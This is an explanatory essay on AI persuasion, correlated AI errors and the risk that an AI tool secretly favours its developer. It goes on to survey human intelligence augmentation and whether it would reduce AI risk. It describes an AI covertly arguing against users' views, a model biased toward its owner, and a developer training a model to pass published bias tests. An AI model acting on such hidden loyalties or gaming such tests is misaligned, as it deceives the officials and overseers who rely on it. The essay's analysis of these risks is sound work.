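AI tools that can explain a decision well can also influence it. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. A ministry could use these abilities to explain a sound policy, but a company could also use them to persuade the ministry to adopt a bad one.

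AI persuasion seems to work much better when it is open than when it is covert. In an experiment with 3,160 people, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*) had a chatbot covertly argue against each person's views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. This moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point after eight weeks, compared with 21 points after a single openly persuasive conversation.

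This is somewhat reassuring about everyday chatbots, at least over eight weeks and on one kind of issue. It is less reassuring for the adviser, because he invites the AI to argue openly when he asks which option to recommend and why, and automation bias may make him less likely to check the answer. Even small effects can matter if enough people use the same system. If a chatbot moved half the voters by one point in a referendum heading for 50.2% to 49.8%, it could change the result.

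### Shared mistakes and hidden loyalties

Human advisers make different mistakes, and some of these cancel out when a government consults several. If n forecasts each have an error with standard deviation σ, and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the average has an error with standard deviation

σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

With σ at 10 percentage points and independent errors, the average of 100 forecasts is typically off by 1 point. If the forecasters all consult similar models and ρ rises to 0.5, the average is typically off by 7.1 points, and even using 10,000 forecasts would hardly reduce the error. The adviser might mistake agreement among ten ministries for strong evidence when all ten had consulted the same model. Larger groups also aren't always more accurate. In the summer tournament, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, far worse than the team of the best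 ten. Weaker bots may have caused much of that difference, but averaging didn't remove their errors.

Some of an AI tool's errors could serve the interests of its owner. *The Need for Trustworthy AI* argues that people who rely on AI assistants need to know that the assistants aren't secretly working for someone else. A ministry adviser assessing an agreement has a particular reason to worry, because the company that supplies the ministry's AI may also be a party to the agreement.

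Forethought suggests testing whether a model favours its own developer by describing the same incident twice and changing only the name of the company responsible. The model is biased if, over many such pairs, it judges its developer's accidents more gently than a rival's. A developer could train a model to pass the published pairs, so testers would have to keep writing new ones. The test also can't detect a bias in favour of the whole AI industry, because that bias would affect both descriptions equally.

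### Showing that a tool deserves trust

Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* warns that an early but mediocre tool could become so popular that better ones can't replace it, especially if people ask the tool itself which sources to trust. Automated software development could make this worse. Building a good fact-checker now takes editorial judgement, which Forethought thinks responsible groups tend to have more of. If the work comes to depend mainly on computing power, anyone with enough money could build a convincing fact-checker.

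A public record of past forecasts provides some protection, but it works poorly for rare events. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 100 unrelated disasters whose true chance is 3%. There is about a 19% chance that at most one will happen, which would make the forecasts look accurate. A government would need hundreds of such forecasts to detect the error reliably, and few institutions face the same kind of potential disaster that often.

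Some advice can't be checked against later events. An adviser who uses AI to help decide what a country owes to future generations, for example, may feel that it has clarified his thinking when it has only persuaded him. Forethought fears that training models on such reactions would produce tools that satisfy people without bringing them closer to the truth. It has no clear solution, but it wants research on training methods that would give people better reasons to trust the results. If governments widely adopted such tools before anyone found a solution, people could gradually lose influence over decisions that they still formally made.

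Forethought recommends that independent groups with modest budgets focus on testing tools that richer organisations build, and that developers leave records that outsiders can inspect. The adviser can't establish a new tool's track record in ten days, so the ministry would have to start testing it on ordinary decisions and recording the results long before an urgent one arrived.

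## Ways of raising human intelligence

Even a good briefing tool doesn't make an adviser more capable himself. If he can't follow a dispute over how to verify an agreement, he still has to trust whatever explains it to him. Intelligence augmentation would make people better at such problems, although most of the methods would benefit his successors rather than him.

Benson-Tilsen's *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024) covers most of the proposals and is also a work of advocacy. He wants there to be many people whose problem-solving ability is seven standard deviations above average, because he thinks nobody alive can work out how to build advanced AI safely. That would be an IQ of 205, which about one person in 800 billion would reach.

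### What IQ captures and misses

People who do well on one kind of mental test, such as vocabulary, tend to do well on others, such as spotting patterns in shapes. An IQ test combines several kinds of task and converts the result into a score relative to the rest of the population, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. A 15-point gain would move someone from the average to above about 84% of the population.

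IQ helps predict how far people go in education and work, and researchers can measure it cheaply in very large groups. Benson-Tilsen therefore accepts it as a target, though he calls it a very imperfect proxy. He also wants creativity, wisdom, taste and judgement, which IQ tests hardly measure. The researcher with the overnight change needed some of these because she had to think of asking what an empty list of failures means after a timeout, whereas people taking an IQ test are given the questions.

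Intelligence test scores are also noisy. The UK Biobank, a database of health and genetic information from half a million British volunteers, used a 13-question test that takes only a few minutes. When people take it twice, their scores correlate at about 0.61. Test designers can't tell an IQ of 190 from one of 205, because they would need to test many people at that level to set the norms. A programme that aimed that high would have to judge its success by what people achieved.

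### Why evolution left few free gains

Benson-Tilsen starts from a constraint called Algernon's law, after *Flowers for Algernon*, Daniel Keyes's story about a mouse and a man whose surgically raised intelligence doesn't last. If evolution could have made a change to the human brain but didn't, the change probably doesn't help people leave more descendants. A change that raises intelligence should therefore either have a drawback or be one that evolution couldn't have made.

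This may explain why pills and brain training have a poor record. A drug that shifts the level of one brain chemical makes a change that evolution could easily have made. Such treatments mostly help people who are tired, ill or lacking something they need. Removing lead from drinking water does protect children's intelligence, but a country can't repeat the gain once the lead is gone.

The law has exceptions, and every serious method relies on at least one. Natural selection is too weak to remove every slightly harmful variant, so people can still make gains by selecting among genomes more strictly. Devices can use metal wires and radio, which were not available to evolution. Some old constraints have also eased: a brain that burned an extra 200 calories a day would have been dangerous in a famine but is easy to feed where food is plentiful. People may also want more intelligence than natural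 selection favored, and accept lower fertility to get it.

| Method | Possible gain | Wait once the method works | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embryo selection | About 3 to 8 IQ points | 20 years or more | Few embryos and weak predictions |
| Repeated or chromosome selection | About 50 points, if a long extrapolation holds | 20 years or more | Turning a laboratory cell into a healthy embryo |
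| Germline editing | Similar in principle | 20 years or more | Hundreds of accurate edits to the right variants |
| Gene editing in adult brains | At most 30 to 45 points | Months or years | Getting the editor into brain cells |
| Brain interfaces | Unknown | Months or years | Far too few connections |
| Brain emulation | Unknown, possibly very large | Little | Poor understanding of how neurons change |

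The first three methods are forms of reprogenetics, which means choosing or changing the genome of a future child. Their benefits come only after the child has grown up and trained.

### Choosing among embryos

Companies already sell embryo selection. In IVF, a clinic fertilises several eggs, grows the embryos for about five days and takes a few cells from each. A company reads the DNA and calculates a polygenic score, which predicts a trait by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* (Porneso, 2026) gives the example of height, where each copy of a variant adds 0.1 to 1 millimetre. The parents can then choose the embryo with the highest score.

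The expected gain in IQ over a randomly chosen embryo is

gain = i × √(R²/2) × 15.

Here i is how far the best of several random draws lies above the average, in standard deviations, and R² is the share of the variation in IQ that the score explains among unrelated people. The formula halves R² because the genetic variance among embryos from the same parents is only half that among unrelated people. For ten embryos, i is 1.54. With a score that explains 12% of the variation, the gain is 1.54 × √0.06 × 15, or about 5.7 points.

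| Embryos to choose from | Expected gain with the same score |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2.1 points |
| 5 | 4.3 |
| 10 | 5.7 |
| 20 | 6.9 |
| 100 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 11.9 |

*Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a critique of the method, describes even ten embryos as optimistic. Some embryos also fail to become pregnancies, and if the best of the ten fails, the expected gain from the second best is only 3.7 points. Porneso thinks parents need at least five embryos for the ranking to be useful, so the method is better suited to couples who could conceive without IVF than to the infertile couples who use IVF now.

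With an average gain of 5.7 IQ points, a child from the top-ranked embryo would outscore a child from a randomly chosen one only about 65% of the time, if siblings' IQs correlate at 0.5.

### How well the scores work within a family

A genetic score can predict IQ across a population partly by picking up differences in upbringing. If richer families happen to carry certain variants more often, and their children get better schooling, those variants will appear to raise IQ. That part of the prediction doesn't help parents choose between their embryos, which would all grow up in the same home. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* describes the remedy of testing whether the sibling with the higher score also has the higher ability.

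*Science fictions* takes its figures from a large sibling study by Howe and colleagues (2022), which estimated that common variants could explain at most 14% of the variance in IQ within families. At that limit, even a perfect polygenic score based on common variants would yield a gain of only about 6 IQ points from selecting among ten embryos. The scores available when the essay was published explained 4.9%, which gives 3.6 points by the same formula. The essay also cites Young and colleagues (2022), who found that the direct effects of a person's own variants on cognitive ability correlated at −0.59 with the effects associated with the parents' variants. Taken literally, this means that variants that raise a child's cognitive ability when the child has them tend to be associated with lower ability when only the parents have them. An unknown bias is a more likely explanation, and it could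 also distort the polygenic scores.

Newer genetic scores do better. In 4,642 pairs of siblings from the UK Biobank, an extra standard deviation of one commercial score went with 0.41 standard deviations of test performance across the population and 0.36 within families, so the score kept 88% of its predictive effect between siblings. The within-family figure implies a gain of 5.8 IQ points from choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos. If the cognitive test had no noise, that figure would rise to about 0.46 and the gain to 7.4 points. The company keeps its method secret, so outsiders can't verify the score's accuracy. A comparison score built from published data also kept most of its effect within families, but researchers using another dataset found a larger drop.

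| Basis of the estimate | Gain from the best of ten embryos |
|---|---|
| Best score available in 2016 | About 3 points |
| Best possible score, if it explains 14% | About 6 |
| Commercial score, measured on a noisy test | 5.8 |
| The same score, corrected for noise | 7.4 |
| Nucleus Genomics' model | About 7.2 |
| Older ceiling, if variants explain a third | About 9 |

The first and last rows come from Branwen's *Embryo selection*, an early, detailed calculation. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* puts the gain for Herasight, another company in the field, at 6 to 9 points, depending on the number of embryos. The estimates differ less than the debate about them suggests. Noise in the tests also makes the 14% ceiling too low. If the tests behind it were as noisy as the UK Biobank's, the true ceiling would be about 0.14/0.61, or 23%, and the gain about 8 points.

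Marketing has made the gain from embryo selection look larger. Nucleus advertises a 14.3-point difference among ten embryos, but Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* explains that this is the gap between the highest- and lowest-ranked. Parents without the test would pick at random and would rarely get the lowest-ranked embryo. The advantage over an average embryo is half the gap, and that figure is a model's estimate, because nobody has followed children born after this kind of selection to check it.

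In September 2026 the National Advertising Division, the US advertising industry's own watchdog, concluded that Nucleus Genomics had not shown it could accurately identify which embryo would have the highest adult IQ. Nucleus will appeal, according to The Biotech Times' *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims* (2026). The American Society for Reproductive Medicine had stated in December 2025 that the evidence didn't support the accuracy, safety or clinical value of polygenic embryo screening.

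Ranking embryos by predicted intelligence requires only a correlation between genetic markers and intelligence, and the sibling tests show there is one. Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby* objects that intelligence has no definitive genetic markers like those for Huntington's disease. That is true, and parents who expect such certainty will be misled, but the better criticism is that the correlation is small. *Science fictions* notes that the same person's scores on IQ tests taken a month apart differ by an average of 8 points. Most estimates of the gain from embryo selection are smaller than that.

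The scores also work less well for some families, because most of the underlying studies used people of European ancestry. Among American children, the commercial score's effect was about 89% as large in Hispanic participants as in those of European ancestry, 66% as large in African Americans and 59% as large in East Asian Americans, though the last group was small. A 5.7-point gain would shrink to roughly 3.8 points for an African American couple. Branwen put the extra cost for people already having IVF at $1,500 plus $200 an embryo, in 2016 dollars, which is far less than the cost of the IVF itself.

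US federal law doesn't stop parents from choosing embryos by predicted intelligence, while Britain's fertility regulator bars clinics from selecting embryos by polygenic score. Demand may be stronger than people admit when asked in general terms. In a study described in *Public treats risks for low intelligence and heart disease similarly* (Dolan, 2026), 61% of people were willing to screen embryos for non-medical traits. When 1,467 Americans had to pick between two embryos, they avoided a high risk of low IQ almost as strongly as a high risk of heart disease. D'Agostino (2026) observes in *Optimized Offspring* that some families are already buying a possible genetic advantage that others can't afford. The advantage is modest, at about six IQ points, but it would add to the schooling that wealthy parents already buy.

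### Building a genome from chosen parts

Selecting among whole embryos wastes most of the variation between them, because a good chromosome usually comes with several bad ones. Choosing each chromosome separately would be far more powerful. If each of a person's 46 chromosomes accounts for an equal share of the variance in a polygenic score, each one's contribution has a standard deviation of 1/√46, and picking the best of ten copies of each would raise the score by 46 × 1.54/√46, or 10.4 standard deviations.

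| What someone chooses | Gain in the score | IQ gain if the score explains 12% |
|---|---|---|
| The best of ten embryos | 1.1 standard deviations | 5.7 points |
| The better copy of each chromosome from two parents | 3.8 | 20 |
| The best of ten copies for every chromosome | 10.4 | 54 |

The child in the second row would inherit all its genes from two parents, while the child in the third would have many genetic parents. No laboratory has yet produced a human embryo by either method.

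Benson-Tilsen also describes iterated meiotic selection, which would repeat the choice over many generations of cells without any children being born in between:

1. A laboratory grows stem cells from several people.
2. It makes them go through meiosis, the division that produces eggs and sperm by shuffling the chromosomes and halving their number.
3. It reads the new cells' genomes and keeps those with the best scores.
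4. It fuses pairs of the chosen cells and begins again.

If each round selected as strongly as picking the best of ten embryos, ten rounds would add about 11 standard deviations of score, provided the cells still differed enough to choose between. Ten human generations take about 250 years, but Benson-Tilsen guesses that the laboratory version would take a few months and cost roughly $100,000.

It depends on inducing meiosis in human cells that can then keep dividing in culture, which is not yet possible. Japanese researchers produced healthy mice from laboratory-grown eggs in 2016, but work with human cells is much less advanced. In 2025, a team at Oregon Health & Science University put the DNA of skin cells into donated human eggs and fertilised them. A few grew into early embryos, all with abnormal chromosomes.

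Benson-Tilsen thinks the main bottleneck is epigenetic. Eggs and sperm carry chemical marks on their DNA that determine which genes the embryo will use, and some genes work only if the mark came from the correct parent. A cell that has spent months in a dish may have the wrong marks even if its genome is excellent. Researchers don't fully understand which marks a healthy embryo needs or how to restore them, and a mistake could cause a miscarriage or a severe developmental disorder.

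### What a 50-point gain assumes

Benson-Tilsen estimates that 10 standard deviations of selection on a genetic score would raise IQ by 50 points. The score explains more than 12% of the variation in IQ, which he rounds down to a ninth, so the gain is 10 × √(1/9) × 15. A child of average parents would then have an expected IQ of about 150. Reaching his target of 205 would take another 55 points, from exceptional parents or much better scores.

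The genome contains enough variants for such a change. Suppose 10,000 variants each add the same small amount to IQ, and half of all chromosomes carry the helpful version of each. The average person has 10,000 of the 20,000 possible helpful copies, with a standard deviation of about 71. A score 10 standard deviations above average requires only about 700 more. It is unclear whether each copy would still add the same amount as more accumulated.

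The estimate assumes that the variants cause the difference in IQ. An estimate of 50 points falls to 44 if 88% of the effect is direct, as in the sibling test, and to 25 if only half is. It also assumes that the measured effects will hold in the world where the child grows up. In Porneso's hypothetical example, a score for educational achievement calculated from women in the sixteenth century, when few could attend school, would predict nothing today.

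The estimate relies on a range of scores that nobody has observed. By chance, only about one person in 10²³ would score 10 standard deviations above average, and far fewer people than that have ever lived. Farm animals give some reason to think that a trait can move that far. At eight weeks, meat chickens of a 2005 breed weighed more than four times as much as those of a 1957 breed on the same feed. But heavy chickens are prone to leg and heart problems, the kind of trade-off that Algernon's law predicts. Breeders also raised every generation to adulthood and could drop lines that did badly, a check that ten rounds of selection in a dish would not include.

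The evidence about side effects is fairly encouraging within the normal range of intelligence. Among American children, those with higher scores on the commercial predictor had fewer symptoms of attention disorders and psychosis, and no significant increase in autistic traits. These comparisons were between families, so better homes may explain some of the benefit, but they are still evidence against the idea that higher intelligence within the normal range seriously harms mental health. They are much weaker evidence about how a person with 700 extra variants would fare. A cautious programme would therefore start with a gain of perhaps 15 points and see how the children fared before going further, which would take decades at each step.

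### Editing embryos

Selection can only use variants that the parents or donors already carry, and each variant comes with the DNA next to it on the chromosome. Germline editing directly changes the DNA of an embryo, an egg, a sperm or the cells that produce eggs and sperm, and the resulting child can pass the changes on to their own children. The best-known tool, CRISPR, uses a short guide molecule to find a matching stretch of DNA, which an enzyme then cuts. Newer editors can replace a single letter without cutting both strands.

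Intelligence is a poor target for gene editing. Most of the variants in a polygenic score lie in parts of the genome with no known function, as Porneso points out, and many are merely close to the variant that affects intelligence. Selection still works because neighbouring stretches of DNA are usually inherited together, but editing a neighbouring variant has no effect on intelligence. If a fifth of the variants in the score are causal, 700 edits have the effect of 140.

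Accuracy also becomes harder to maintain as the number of edits grows. If each edit carried a one-in-a-thousand risk of a harmful mistake somewhere in the genome, about half of all cells would contain at least one such mistake after 700 edits. A laboratory that edited stem cells in a dish could check the results and discard the damaged cells, but it would then have to turn a good cell into an embryo, which faces the same epigenetic obstacle as repeated selection.

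In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. Neither girl received the exact change he had intended, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"*, reports that researchers have since edited human embryos at the single-cell stage. An edit made later may reach only some of the child's cells. This was laboratory research, far from producing a pregnancy, let alone from editing hundreds of variants at once.

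Britain bans implanting edited embryos. In the United States, Congress bars the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials of such embryos, through a clause it first put into a budget law in 2015 and has since renewed. Both rules apply whether the edits are meant to prevent disease or raise intelligence.

A future child can't consent to any of this. Benson-Tilsen acknowledges this and replies that the same methods could also make the child exceptionally healthy and sane. The child would benefit from that but still would not have chosen the changes. Parents make many big decisions for their children, but these changes would be permanent and, with editing, would also pass to grandchildren. Children conceived to help with a particular problem might also grow up not wanting to work on it.

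### Editing genes in adult brains

The proposal is to send gene editors into adults' brains and change the same variants there. Adults can consent to treatment, and some could work on hard problems soon afterwards.

The hardest part is getting gene editors into the brain's neurons. The brain has about 86 billion of them, and a barrier of tightly joined cells keeps out most large molecules in the blood. In 2025, doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby with an editor designed for his rare mutation. It corrected a single letter of DNA in the liver, which readily takes up particles from the blood. Augmentation would need hundreds of changes in the brain, which does not readily take up such particles. Doctors also couldn't inspect the edited neurons one by one and discard the damaged ones, as a laboratory can with stem cells.

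Many of the relevant genes also act while the brain is developing. In an adult, the brain's main connections have already formed, and the editors would miss many cells. If half of the effect is still available in adults and the edits reach 30% of cells, a change that would add 50 IQ points in an embryo would add about 7.5 in an adult, assuming the losses multiply. Benson-Tilsen puts the optimistic ceiling at two or three standard deviations, or 30 to 45 points. Nobody has tested whether editing genes in an adult's brain can raise intelligence.

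He also considers drugs that would return adult brain cells to a more childlike state in which they learn faster, and transplants of more than 100 million laboratory-grown neurons. He hasn't examined the drug idea closely enough to say whether it makes sense. The transplants would require risky surgery, and the new neurons would have to connect usefully with the old ones. Surgeons have done smaller transplants to treat brain damage, but replacing lost cells is easier than improving a healthy brain.

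### Connecting brains to computers and to other brains

A brain-computer interface records signals from neurons, and some devices can also stimulate them. In January 2024, Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company, gave its implant to a man paralysed from the shoulders down. The device had 1,024 electrodes on 64 threads. He could soon move a cursor and play chess by thinking, although most of the threads slipped out of place within weeks. By September 2025, the company had implanted its device in 12 people.

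These patients benefit greatly, but they are regaining an ability that most people already have. In 2023 a Stanford team's implant let a woman who had lost her speech to motor neurone disease produce 62 words a minute, compared with about 160 in ordinary conversation. The researcher with the overnight change can already type, and typing doesn't limit how well she understands the code.

Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point about getting information into the brain in *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, part of the online supplement to their book. They note that a screen already does this, and that the visual system is good at absorbing the information. An implant would be an improvement only if it could deliver knowledge in a form that fits a person's existing beliefs and skills, and nobody knows what that form is. Benson-Tilsen agrees that programmers don't know how to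 write code whose output a brain could use for thinking.

He is more hopeful about connecting brain tissue to brain tissue, because neurons on both sides could learn to use the link. Long-distance nerve fibres make up about half of the human brain, compared with about a tenth of a rodent's, which suggests that communication between distant areas matters for thinking. One version would add electronic links between areas of a single brain. He guesses that this would take more than a million connections to make a major difference, while existing implants have fewer than 10,000. Going from 1,024 electrodes to a million would take ten doublings, or 20 years if the number doubled every two years. Electrodes also currently kill more neurons than they record from, so scaling up today's devices would destroy some of the tissue they were meant to connect.

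A link between two people's brains might need a hundred times fewer connections, which is why Benson-Tilsen thinks it is worth trying early. It would be faster than speech and might convey half-formed thoughts. It is unknown whether two linked people could solve problems that they couldn't solve by talking. Each might still understand only part of the problem, like two reviewers who split a code change between them.

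Regulators can approve such implants for people with paralysis because these patients have much to gain. But a healthy volunteer would risk bleeding and infection for an unproven benefit, and might depend for years on the company that maintains the device. A two-way link also raises an unusual consent problem, because each person may reveal thoughts they never chose to share.

### Emulating a brain

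Brain emulation would involve scanning a human brain in fine detail and running a working simulation of it on a computer. The simulated person could then think faster or exist in many copies, and programmers could test improvements and undo the ones that failed. The simulated brain could also be larger than a skull allows.

In 2024 researchers published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many. Scale is one difficulty, and another is that a wiring diagram doesn't show how the connections behave. Biologists mapped the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* in 1986 and still can't reproduce everything the worm does. Benson-Tilsen stresses the slow changes inside neurons, which take more than about five seconds. Thinking and learning depend on these changes, and scientists understand them much less well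 than the fast electrical signals.

He opposes this route mainly because getting halfway could be dangerous. Researchers who could simulate parts of a brain, but not a whole person, might have discovered how to build a powerful AI. The values of an emulation that almost worked might also be distorted. The deep brain structures that shape what people care about vary more in their physiology than the cortex does, so they would be harder to copy correctly. If engineers filled the gaps with whatever made the emulation perform well, they could create an able mind that no longer wanted what the original person wanted.

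Consent would be difficult here too. Someone could agree to a scan, but the emulation might object to being copied, altered or switched off, and no country has a law on whether it would have that right.

### Who pays for the work

Very little money goes specifically to strong augmentation. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, included a themed round for "Human Self-Enhancement and Empowerment" in 2026. According to its *SFF-2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*, the round would give away $2 million to $4 million, as much as the fund set aside for climate change or for animal welfare. Benson-Tilsen, one of the people recommending grants, told applicants that he was most interested in methods that could make people geniuses, and favoured reprogenetics.

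Investors and medical funders spend far more on related technology, and they invest where customers already exist. Neuralink raised $650 million in 2025, and Founders Fund, a firm linked to investor Peter Thiel, backs the fertility start-up Nucleus. CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing* reports that Nucleus screens embryos for about 2,000 hereditary diseases and makes several extra predictions, including one for intelligence.

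Medical demand helps augmentation wherever patients need the same technology. Infertile couples would benefit from laboratory-made eggs, so research on the epigenetic problem has a medical purpose and a possible market. Paralysed people benefit from better electrodes, but a few thousand may be enough to control a computer or restore speech. No group of patients clearly needs a million connections between healthy parts of the brain, and a charity with $4 million can't pay for them.

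## Whether smarter humans would reduce the risk from AI

Benson-Tilsen, Yudkowsky and Soares want strong augmentation mainly because of the danger from AI. Augmentation might reduce that danger by letting people keep up with AI as it becomes more powerful and keep checking its work. Or augmented people might solve alignment, if AI development stopped for long enough. Yudkowsky and Soares reject the idea that augmented people could keep up with AI, but they defend the hope that such people could solve alignment.

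### Keeping up with AI

In *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare augmented people to cyborg horses racing a Model T. A mechanical horse as fast as a car could be built in principle, but nobody could have built one with 1908 technology, even with a twenty-year head start. A person who could download knowledge and control ten computers by thought would still be competing with an AI that did the same ten thousand times faster, on a million computers.

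The comparison seems right for all the biological methods. A child conceived next year with carefully chosen genes would start doing research in about 2050, whereas the pace of progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled since late 2025. A company can also run thousands of copies of a model, which would be possible with a gifted researcher only through brain emulation, a distant prospect. As long as AI development continues at near its present speed, augmentation can't replace AI help for the researcher reviewing the overnight change.

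### Solving alignment during a halt

The hope that augmented people could solve alignment depends on four claims. The first is that alignment has a solution, but people of today's ability are nowhere near it. The second is that more able people would know when their own solutions were wrong. The third is that they would start out with human motives, so nobody would have to align them first. The fourth is that governments would halt AI development beforehand, for years or decades. Yudkowsky and Soares make this case in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think augmentation is the most promising of many things to try during a halt, though they are very unsure it would work.

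They take the number of researchers who hope to hand alignment to AI as a sign of how hard it is. But researchers may want help because their field had only about 600 full-time members in 2025, even if they are capable of solving the problem themselves. In *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence*, an online discussion of the plan, one participant expects alignment to be about as hard as other technical fields and thinks it mainly needs more time and money. If that is right, a halt would help even without augmentation.

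Alignment could also be too hard for augmented people. Another participant doubts that someone with an IQ of 200 could control an AI with an IQ of 2,000. An IQ of 2,000 has no clear meaning, but the gap in ability could be that alarming. The reply is that the person would design the AI's motives so that nobody needed to control it. A weak chess player can write a program that beats her and still be certain that it makes only legal moves, because the rules of chess are short and exact. Nobody can state what people want that briefly and exactly, so augmented researchers would need some other basis for confidence.

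Yudkowsky and Soares care most about the claim that smarter people would be better at knowing when they are wrong, because they expect a failed attempt to align a superintelligence to kill everyone. Alchemists were sure they were close to making gold, but their mistakes harmed few people besides themselves. Einstein, by contrast, worked out general relativity from slight evidence, long before satellite clocks could confirm it. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that people one or two steps beyond Einstein would notice when they were rationalising, and would eventually succeed whenever they expected to.

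The record of history's best scientists is mixed evidence that smarter humans would reduce the risk from AI. Newton spent decades on alchemy, and Einstein spent about his last thirty years on a unified field theory that never worked. Both were right about some very hard problems but failed to see that they were on the wrong track with others. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that this is why people need to become more capable than Einstein, but that answer relies on an ability nobody has observed. A participant in the online discussion suggests that if overconfidence is the main problem, better organisations and habits might correct it. For example, a laboratory could pay a separate team to find flaws and refuse to act until that team had given up looking. This would be much quicker than changing anyone's biology, though it works only if somebody on the team can recognise the flaw.

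The main advantage of augmented people over AI is that they have human motives. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that augmented people would have essentially the same brains and emotions as everyone else, and would need only enough extra ability to work out how to build a safe superintelligence. They accept that others might reasonably fear a power grab by augmented people, but think the danger is manageable if those people are visibly altruistic to begin with, gain ability slowly, and work in an institution with good incentives.

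*Paths and waystations in AI safety* (Carlsmith, 2025) is less reassuring, arguing that people feel safe around one another largely because society limits what any individual can do. History offers little evidence that people routinely turn down the chance to take over when they are likely to succeed. The usual argument for expecting an AI to seek power, that power helps with almost any goal, also applies to human-like motives. Many researchers also want an AI to be willing to let others correct it or switch it off, and people are a poor fit for that.

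His objection applies most strongly to brain emulation, since an emulation that could run as a million fast copies might escape those limits just as an AI might. It applies less to a person with unusual genes, who still needs sleep and colleagues and can be imprisoned. But the condition that people be visibly altruistic is hard to combine with reprogenetics, because nobody can observe an embryo's character. A programme would have to wait to see which children grew up both kind and interested in alignment.

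Yudkowsky and Soares insist that augmentation can't run alongside AI development, and they say augmented researchers would not win a six-year race against the rest of the industry. They would shut down the leading AI companies first, and they invite people who dislike augmentation to support that step anyway.

The halt would have to be very long. In the comments on *HIA and X-risk part 2*, an essay on human intelligence amplification (HIA) and existential risk, Benson-Tilsen guesses that $200 million to $1 billion could make strong reprogenetics technically possible within 5 or 10 years. The children would then need about 20 years to grow up before they could start any research. A reader guesses that the whole wait would be closer to 50 years, to allow for a lightly modified first generation.

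The delays that AI companies accepted in 2026 lasted weeks. *AI 2040: Plan A*, by Daniel Kokotajlo's team, proposes a longer slowdown agreed between the United States and China (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). Even if AI development stayed slow until the end of 2040, a child conceived in early 2027 would be only 13 by then.

Long halts also carry risks. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith worries that an international halt could concentrate power over AI, give ground to authoritarian states, or let unused computing power and ideas build up until somebody exploits them all at once. He still wants governments to be able to halt AI development, and argues that rivals have less reason to cheat than people assume, because a country that expects others to hold back may be safer holding back too. But if an agreement had a 2% chance of collapsing each year, it would have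 only about a 36% chance of lasting 50 years.

There is still a good reason to start biological research on intelligence augmentation before any pause in AI development. One participant in the online discussion, who works on gene editing, thinks present researchers are more likely than augmented ones to solve alignment, but says it would be a shame to win a pause and have no plan for using it.

### The reversal test

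Some people expect greater intelligence to do more harm than good, for instance by helping people invent deadlier weapons. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, suggest asking them whether it would be better to make everyone slightly less intelligent. If they think that would also be bad, they must believe that today's level is better than the levels just above and below it. Few points on a long scale are better than those on both sides, so they need to explain why today's level is one of them. If they can't, they may be favouring it only because it is the current level.

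Bostrom and Ord cite evidence that people often prefer what they already have. In California, researchers offered electricity customers six combinations of price and reliability. Among customers who already had reliable service, 60.2% chose to keep it, and 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that another group had. In that other group, 58.3% chose to keep their service, and 5.8% chose the first group's.

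Bostrom and Ord consider four reasons why a trait might best be left at its current level, and find none of them convincing for intelligence. The first is that evolution may already have found a good level, as it probably has for the size of the human heart. The second is the expense of changing. The United States, for example, might be right to keep its old units of measurement because switching is expensive, even if metric units are better. The other two are the risk of unexpected harm and the view that people owe nothing to those who would otherwise never exist. Among their replies are that modern life rewards abstract thought more than prehistoric life did, and that greater ability might prevent disasters as well as cause them.

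They add a thought experiment about the downsides of change. A chemical in the water slightly damages everyone's brain, and doctors use a permanent gene therapy to make up for the loss. Years later the chemical disappears, leaving everyone more intelligent than they were before the contamination. Hardly anyone would want to put the chemical back, yet leaving it out has the same result as augmenting people in the first place.

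Benson-Tilsen applies the test to AI in *HIA and X-risk part 1*. He argues that making people less intelligent wouldn't reduce the risk and that the present level of intelligence is unlikely to be the best one, so making people more intelligent would probably reduce the risk. He doesn't regard this as a real proof.

The argument's weakest step is the assumption that lower intelligence wouldn't reduce the risk from AI. People who couldn't design advanced computer chips would have no advanced AI to fear. Humanity may be just intelligent enough to build dangerous AI but not intelligent enough to make it safe. In that case, both much lower and much higher intelligence would be safer than the present level, and a moderate rise could increase the risk by bringing dangerous AI sooner. The reversal test doesn't refute someone who believes this, because she doesn't think today's level is the best.

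Bostrom and Ord also say that the test is less conclusive for large changes, because a wider range of values is more likely to contain a peak. Benson-Tilsen has in mind gains of 30 or 50 IQ points.

### Which research would gain most

Greater human intelligence will speed up many kinds of work, so its effect on AI risk depends on whether it speeds up safety work more than AI development. Benson-Tilsen has argued both sides.

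His main argument in favour is that good outcomes take more understanding than bad ones. Surgery takes more knowledge than cutting a patient open, and a working reactor is much harder to build than a pile of nuclear material that melts down. People who want to build powerful AI can also learn from many failed attempts, while people who want to make it safe may get only one attempt, so they have to get further by thought alone. Intelligence should help most with that kind of work.

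He also gives several less direct reasons. If millions of very able people were curing diseases, there would be less reason to gamble on AI to do it. Smarter AI researchers might understand the danger and stop. And if many obviously brilliant people opposed building superintelligence, those still building it would find it harder to believe they knew better.

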